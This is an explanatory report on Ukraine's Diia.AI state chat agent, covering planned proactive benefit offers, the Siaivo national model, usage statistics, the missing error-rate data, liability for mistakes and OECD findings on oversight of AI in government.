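Oksana Ferchuk became minister of digital transformation in July 2026. In an August interview with the newspaper Ekonomichna Pravda, she described a version of Diia that would tell people what they could get before they asked. The state knows, for example, that someone is studying or has a certain social status. Finance.ua quotes her as saying "We could proactively offer" such a person the programmes open to them. The first such service was due by the end of 2026.

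Ferchuk's wording was more tentative than some of the coverage. InternetUA wrote that the app "will automatically offer" people the programmes and payments they are entitled to, based on whether they are students or belong to a benefit category. Ferchuk said the team had not yet decided how the offers would look. She thought ordinary push notifications could be intrusive and wanted to test other formats.

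#### How an offer differs from an answer

An offer, unlike a request, starts without any words for Gemini to interpret. Diia has to take facts from one or more registries and compare them with the conditions of a programme. For an invented student grant, the rule might look like this:

```
If    the education register lists the person as a current student
and   the person is under 25
and   the person has not already received the grant
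then  show the offer
```

As with fine notices, ordinary software can apply this rule, and Diia would need Gemini only if the student had questions about the grant.

| | Answering a request | Making an offer |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A message from the user | A fact in a registry, or a change to one |
| What the system works out | Which service the user means | Which programmes the person qualifies for |
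| Whose records it needs | Those of the user who asked | Those of everyone who might qualify |
| What an outdated record causes | A document with an error the user can see | An offer to the wrong person, or no offer |

#### Accuracy

An outdated record can cause two kinds of error. If a student has dropped out and the university has not updated the register, Diia will offer them a grant they cannot have. They may waste time applying, but they will find out that they are ineligible. If the register leaves out a current student, that student gets no offer and has no reason to suspect they should have received one.

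If 100,000 students qualify for the grant and the register is right about 98% of them, the other 2,000 would not receive an offer. Diia could not find them through complaints, because they would not know they had missed one. The ministry would have to compare the register with another source, such as the universities' lists. It would also have to keep the ordinary application open and make clear that people who receive no offer may still be eligible.

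Benefit categories are probably harder to determine than student status. A person may belong to several, and their entitlement may depend on income or on who else lives in the household. Each extra condition requires another record to be correct and up to date.

#### Consent

Someone who orders an income certificate has asked Diia to look up their income, but to make unrequested offers, Diia must use people's records before they ask for anything. The ministry could first ask people to agree to such checks, or rely on a law that permits them.

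Asking for consent first gives people more control but weakens the service, because people who don't know about a programme are also unlikely to know to switch on offers. A law could instead cover everyone by default and let people opt out. In either case, Diia could limit the intrusion by checking a person's records only when they open the app, instead of regularly searching everyone's. Neither Ferchuk's remarks in Finance.ua nor InternetUA's summary covers consent.

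An offer's format affects users' privacy as well as how much it annoys them. A notification about a disability benefit could reveal the disability to anyone who sees the phone's screen. A message that appears only after login would avoid that.

A working group was due to draft a Ukrainian law on AI by the end of 2026, according to Litvinova's *Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель* (2026) in Glavcom. It is unclear whether the draft will cover such offers, and simple rules like the one above might not count as AI.

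### Other services by December

The credit report seems to be the only service the ministry added to the agent between the app launch and early December, which brings the total to five.

In September, 24 Kanal listed an electronic accident report for drivers and an electronic queue for crossing the border among the ministry's 2026 plans for Diia as a whole. The ministry may deliver these services through ordinary menus, so they should count as additions to Diia.AI only if it says that people can order them in the chat.

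Kyslyi's September column describes a different next step for the agent. A user would write "I want to open a business" or "I've moved to another city", and the agent would identify the services needed and put them in order. After a move, for example, a person has to register the new address before a residence extract can show it. The agent would have to wait for the registration to finish, detect any failure and keep track of the remaining steps. The five existing services each end after a single document or payment, so they give little evidence of how well the agent would handle a sequence of services.

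### Ukraine's own language model

No Ukrainian model appears to have replaced Gemini in any part of Diia.AI. In late September, Kyslyi still said the agent masks personal data before a message reaches "the cloud language model". The national model, Siaivo ("radiance"), was unfinished.

The ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar are developing Siaivo by adapting one of Google's open Gemma models. InternetUA names Gemma 3 as the base, while Ekonomichna Pravda's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027* names Gemma 4. Part of the work is on the tokeniser, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. Fewer pieces per Ukrainian word would make the model faster.

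In June 2026, Ekonomichna Pravda reported that Siaivo, then in closed testing, was late and would launch in November. By August, Ferchuk was promising a test version by the end of December and public access in January 2027. On 9 November, InternetUA reported that the project was still looking for volunteers to check automatically recognised text against scans of the original documents and correct mistakes. Two days later, according to InternetUA, the government ordered the creation of a national collection of Ukrainian texts for training language models, with a deadline of three months after the order takes effect. That deadline falls in February at the earliest, so the January version may lack some of the material.

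It is unclear whether Ferchuk plans to use Siaivo in Diia. On 10 August, InternetUA, summarising her interview with DOU, reported that the model would become the basis for future state services, including Diia.AI and an assistant in the education app Mriia. The next day, Ekonomichna Pravda quoted her as saying, "I don't think it will be connected with Diia."

The two accounts may be compatible. Ekonomichna Pravda had asked whether people would use Siaivo through the Diia app or a separate interface. Her answer rules out a Siaivo button in Diia, at least for now, but the ministry could still replace Gemini with Siaivo as the model behind the existing chat. She gave no date for that in either account.

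The ministry has reason to consider a switch. It plans to favour models that run on its own servers and that suppliers cannot control remotely, according to a Reuters report that the news site ZN.ua summarised in *Мінцифри обиратиме моделі штучного інтелекту, які працюють на серверах України* (2026). Kyslyi told 24 Kanal in June that personal data should stay in Ukraine, and that small open models such as Gemma 4 already give decent answers when developers connect them to the right sources.

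That argument is also a reason not to wait for Siaivo. In August the ministry's AI centre published a ranking of models by how well they handle Ukrainian, partly to help choose models for state apps. InternetUA reports that a version of Gemma 4 was among the leaders. The ministry could keep users' messages out of Google's cloud by moving Diia.AI to an unmodified Gemma model on Ukrainian servers, much as the economy ministry did for veterinary licences. It would then have to provide its own computing power for the app's millions of users.

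## What the figures to December 2026 show about use, accuracy and errors

The ministry announced user numbers for Diia.AI from its first day on the portal to its first month in the app, but said far less about how often the agent was right. Most counts are round minimums such as "more than 200,000", so anything calculated from them is approximate.

Fedorov released the most detailed figures the day after the portal launch, and dev.ua's *Let's make Ukraine an AI-friendly state* lists them. The minister's figures for the end of September appear in dev.ua's *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"* and in glavnoe.in.ua's *Diia.AI Becomes the World's First State AI Assistant* (2025). Bornyakov's count from the Mintsyfra Summit is in glavnoe.in.ua's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world's first national AI agent for public services* (2026). The largest number, 3 million app users, comes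 from EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026), which attributes it to the ministry without identifying the statement.

| Date | Where | Users | Messages or documents | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Portal | 4,364 | 19,344 messages, 425 income certificates | Fedorov |
| Mid-September 2025 | Portal | 20,000 | 64,000 messages | Ministry of Digital Transformation |
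| 29 September 2025 | Portal | More than 35,000 | More than 1,000 certificates | Fedorov |
| Late 2025 | Portal | More than 120,000 | Not given | Digital State UA |
| 5 February 2026 | Portal | More than 200,000 | Not given | Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine |
| March 2026 | Portal | More than 200,000 | More than 6,000 certificates | Tsvok |
| 14 May 2026 | Portal | More than 350,000 | About 2 million messages | Bornyakov |
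| 15 May 2026 | App | 100,000 | Not given | Koval |
| About 21 May 2026 | Probably the app | 1 million | Not given | razomua.media, naming no source |
| Late May 2026 | App | Almost 2 million | Not given | Koval |
| Mid-June 2026 | App | 3 million | Not given | The ministry, according to EconoTimes |

The agent gained about 1,200 new users a day on the portal in September, 1,300 a day from then until early February, and 1,500 a day from February to mid-May. By then it had reached about 5% of the portal's 7 million users.

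The agent in the Diia app reached one in eight of the app's 24 million users in a month. The first million took a week, the second about another week, and the third roughly two. The first million may include the portal's 350,000 users, because razomua.media wrote only that "the service" had a million users. A slowdown like this is normal when a new feature appears in an app that millions of people already have, because curious users try it first.

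All these counts are cumulative, so they can only go up, and someone who opened the chat once in May counts the same as someone who uses it every week. In mid-November, EconoTimes was still citing the first-month figure, five months after that month ended, and that figure doesn't show whether the 3 million came back.

### Using the agent and getting a document

On the first day, users ordered 425 certificates, equal to about 10% of the number of people who tried the agent. By the end of September the ratio had dropped to about 3%, and in March 2026 it was still 3%, with 6,000 certificates for 200,000 users. The share of users who got a certificate could be a little lower, because one person can order several.

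Fedorov said that the first day's 425 certificates made up 23% of all those ordered that day, which the ministry later rounded up to a quarter. The chat's share did not stay that high. Six thousand certificates in about six months is some 33 a day. Diia as a whole handled about 3,000 requests a day in 2023, so if demand was similar, the chat's share averaged around 1%.

Many people probably ordered a certificate on launch day just to see if it worked. After that, those who needed one seem to have kept using the menu, which they already knew.

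The 3% also understates how useful the agent was, since advice and record lookups produce no document. But the 200,000 users include people who received poor advice or left after a greeting. The ministry's announcements do not separate these groups, so "used the agent" means only that a person opened a conversation, or perhaps sent a message.

EconoTimes leaves this distinction unclear for the app. It reports that 3 million citizens used the agent "to generate records and pay fines", which probably describes what the agent is for rather than 3 million completed services. Applying the portal's 3% to the app would give a guess of 90,000 documents, but the app offers different and more popular services. A driver who opens a fine notice might count as a user without typing anything.

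A better measure would be the share of all residence extracts that people order by chat. The ministry can compare chat orders with a total of more than a million extracts a month. If the agent handled 200,000 a month, it would be a major way of getting the document, whereas 5,000 would mean that most of the 3 million had been exploring the service without ordering an extract.

Message counts exist only for the portal. The average was 4.4 messages per user on the first day, 3.2 over the first two weeks and 5.7 by May 2026. Conversations on the first day averaged three messages, so 5.7 messages is about two conversations per person in eight and a half months. Some people, including those who kept trying to break the agent, must have used it much more than that, so many others probably tried it only once.

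### 350,000 users or 350,000 documents

Bornyakov appears to have given incompatible figures for the portal's results on consecutive days. At the summit on 14 May, he cited more than 350,000 users and about 2 million messages. The next day, at DOU Day, he cited more than 350,000 certificates issued and over 6 million requests, according to dev.ua.

The figure of 350,000 certificates cannot be right. Tsvok had counted just over 6,000 in March, and the portal's agent could issue only income certificates. It would have had to issue more than 5,000 a day to reach 350,000 by mid-May, well above the usual number for Diia as a whole. The figure matches the user count exactly, so either Bornyakov or dev.ua probably mixed up people and documents. EconoTimes also cites a June ministry update reporting 2 million messages from more than 350,000 Ukrainians.

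That June update repeats the May numbers. The ministry presumably reused them, since the portal probably kept gaining users in the weeks between.

The 6 million requests are harder to explain. They average about 700,000 a month over eight and a half months, while 2 million messages average about 235,000. The lower average is much closer to Ovcharenko's forecast of 300,000 a month, published by the Ministry of Digital Transformation.

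Both numbers could be correct if they count different things. One message may set off several requests inside the system, such as a guardrail check, a call to Gemini and a registry query. At three requests per message, 2 million messages would produce 6 million requests. Alternatively, the 2 million might leave out messages that the guardrail blocked, which would mean that two thirds of the traffic was hostile, as dev.ua's wording suggests. Bornyakov's remarks don't show which explanation is right. The 2 million is the safer figure because it comes from two separate statements and agrees with the technical director's forecast.

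### Satisfaction and time saved

The case study on Apolitical reports user satisfaction "above 80%" during the initial rollout, but does not state who measured it, how many people responded or what they were asked. The score probably comes from the ratings that users can give after each reply. If so, it covers only the replies that people chose to rate and omits anyone who gave up and closed the chat without rating a reply. If users rated one in twenty of the replies to the 64,000 messages from the first two weeks, for example, the score would be based on 3,200 ratings.

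Nor does 80% satisfaction mean 80% accuracy, because people usually rate a reply before they can tell whether it is correct.

The two claims about savings are forecasts. One is that the agent will save citizens more than a million hours a year. Apolitical gives no calculation for this figure. To save a million hours, the agent would need to handle 6 million requests a year if each saved ten minutes, or 60 million if each saved one minute.

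Six million requests a year is conceivable now that the agent is in the app, but ten minutes saved on each is a generous assumption, because ordering a residence extract from the portal's menu takes about a minute. Even if all 12.8 million extracts ordered in 2025 had gone through the chat and each had saved a minute, the total saving would have been about 213,000 hours. Most of the forecast saving must therefore come from people who would otherwise have spent a long time looking for the right service, or from services the agent does not yet offer.

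The other forecast is a 30% reduction in enquiries that need a member of staff, but it is unclear what the 30% is a share of. The support desk's separate AI consultant already closes about 90% of requests, so cutting the remainder by 30% would spare staff about three requests in every hundred. The ministry would also have to work out which of the two tools had caused any fall.

The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar figure for Natalka, a separate chatbot for organisations that want to connect to Diia. Natalka handled over 2,300 requests in five months and reduced specialists' workload by 30%. According to the Apolitical case study, Diia.AI's early figures "will need to be confirmed as usage scales", and the challenges named by the ministry's AI centre include keeping the agent reliable as use grows.

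### The missing error rate

A week after the app launch, razomua.media asked who checks the agent's work when it makes a mistake in a certificate or a document's status. It argued that the ministry publishes figures on reach and speed but no error rate and no procedure for appealing the agent's actions. It also predicted that independent audit would become a political issue if the ministry expanded the agent from three services to dozens by the end of 2026. The article includes no reply from the ministry.

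That expansion did not happen. The app's agent seems to have gained only the credit report by December, but the number of users tripled within about a month of the article.

The Ministry of Digital Transformation has given public assurances about accuracy but no measurements. In the launch announcement, it wrote that Vertex AI guarantees "accuracy of answers", and then that the agent was "still learning". A cloud platform can't guarantee that an answer about subsidies is correct, because that depends on the model, its instructions and how the user words the question. In his September column, Kyslyi wrote that an agent must be controlled, predictable and completely secure, but he gave no figures on mistakes either.

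The ministry may have such figures internally. The OECD reports that Ukraine was evaluating several AI tools, including a virtual assistant for the Diia app, for accuracy and responsiveness, but it gives no results.

Measuring errors would not be very expensive. Officials who know the services could check a random sample of 1,000 conversations against the rules. If they found 50 with a serious mistake, the true rate would probably lie between about 3.5% and 6.5%. This estimate would be precise enough to show whether the agent is improving, and the ministry could publish it without revealing anyone's messages. Even a 1% error rate would misinform 30,000 people if each of the 3 million app users asked one question.

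### Advice, choice of service and registry data

One overall error rate would still combine very different problems:

| Where the mistake starts | Example | How the user might notice | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's advice | The agent leaves out a condition for the housing subsidy | The authorities refuse the application weeks later | Better instructions for the agent, and help for the person affected |
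| The choice of service or its inputs | The income certificate covers 2024 instead of 2025 | The user reads the document | A new order |
| The state registry | The residence extract shows an old address | The user or a kindergarten reads the document | A correction by the agency that keeps the register |

Bad advice is the hardest of these errors to detect, because there is no document to check and a user who is never told about a benefit doesn't know to complain.

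If Gemini chooses the wrong service or year, the ministry could find many of the mistakes in its own records. A person who orders a certificate for 2024 and another for 2025 two minutes later may well have received the wrong one first. Some people need both certificates, so the records would give only a rough estimate, but they would cover every order.

Diia.AI does not cause errors in state registers, and Diia cannot correct them. Koval told WIRED Greece in September 2026 that Diia sends a one-off request to the relevant register, displays the information and keeps no copy in the app. An old address will therefore appear on every new extract until the responsible agency changes the entry. Counting these cases as the agent's errors would understate its accuracy, but they still affect the person holding the document, so the agent should explain where to ask for a correction.

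This also limits how far razomua.media's criticism applies. An appeal challenges a decision, and most of what Diia.AI does involves no decision about anyone's rights. It passes an order to another authority, whose system produces the document. People who receive a wrong extract need it corrected. Appeals matter more for traffic fines, where the police have made a decision and it is unclear whether a driver can contest it in the chat.

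### Who answers for a mistake

Responsibility for an error in a document probably lies with the body that supplied the data. The State Tax Service, whose seal is on the income certificate, would answer for its figures, and complaints about an extract from the residence register would naturally go to the authorities responsible for the register. Ordering the document through chat should not change this.

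The agent's advice is not backed by a registry. If it gave someone the wrong deadline for a grant and they lost the grant, they would most naturally claim against the ministry or the state enterprise that administers Diia, because they were dealing with the state, not with Google or Kitsoft. Article 56 of Ukraine's constitution gives people a right to compensation for harm that public bodies cause through unlawful decisions, actions or inaction. The claimant would have to persuade a court that a mistaken chat reply is an unlawful action and that it caused the loss. Diia's terms of use could also matter, particularly if they describe the replies as guidance that users should check.

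The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine says that the agent saves the full text of each conversation, so users of the portal can go back and show what advice they received. Anyone who relies on that advice for a deadline or a payment would be sensible to save the reply as well.

### The OECD on AI in Ukrainian government

The OECD's assessment covers Ukraine's use of AI across government up to June 2025, just before Diia.AI opened. It describes the conditions in which the ministry launched the agent but does not evaluate the agent itself.

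The OECD praises Ukraine's digital services and its progress in wartime, but finds large gaps in oversight. Ukraine had no standard system for monitoring how AI affected public services, including error rates and efficiency savings, and each project tended to choose its own indicators. Chatbots and other pilots often went live before the government had published any assessment of their impact. This fits the case of Diia.AI, for which officials chose to promote the numbers of users and messages.

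Ukraine is not alone in this, as most countries do not monitor the performance of AI in government, according to the OECD. The OECD recommends a dashboard for Ukraine and points to Singapore, which tracks traffic, user feedback and performance across its government websites and digital services, including those that use AI. It also recommends that every public AI project begin with a risk assessment.

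At the time of the assessment, Ukraine had no dedicated AI supervisor or central register of the AI systems its public bodies used. Formal audits and inspections were still being developed. The Cabinet of Ministers, the digital ministry and the ministry's expert committee supervised AI projects, but the committee had no power to monitor them. The ministry helped oversee a field in which it was also one of the main developers. An outside body would have more reason than the ministry to publish bad results.

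The government planned to create an independent digital regulator whose remit would include AI, and the OECD expected parliament to adopt the law creating it by the end of 2026. A separate AI law, modelled on the European Union's AI Act, was in preparation. Under that act, a chatbot normally has to make clear that people are talking to a machine, while systems that assess eligibility for public benefits face much stricter duties, including risk management and technical documentation. Diia.AI's existing services look closer to the chatbot category, but the planned offers based on registry data could come closer to eligibility assessment, because Diia would have to work out who appears to qualify.
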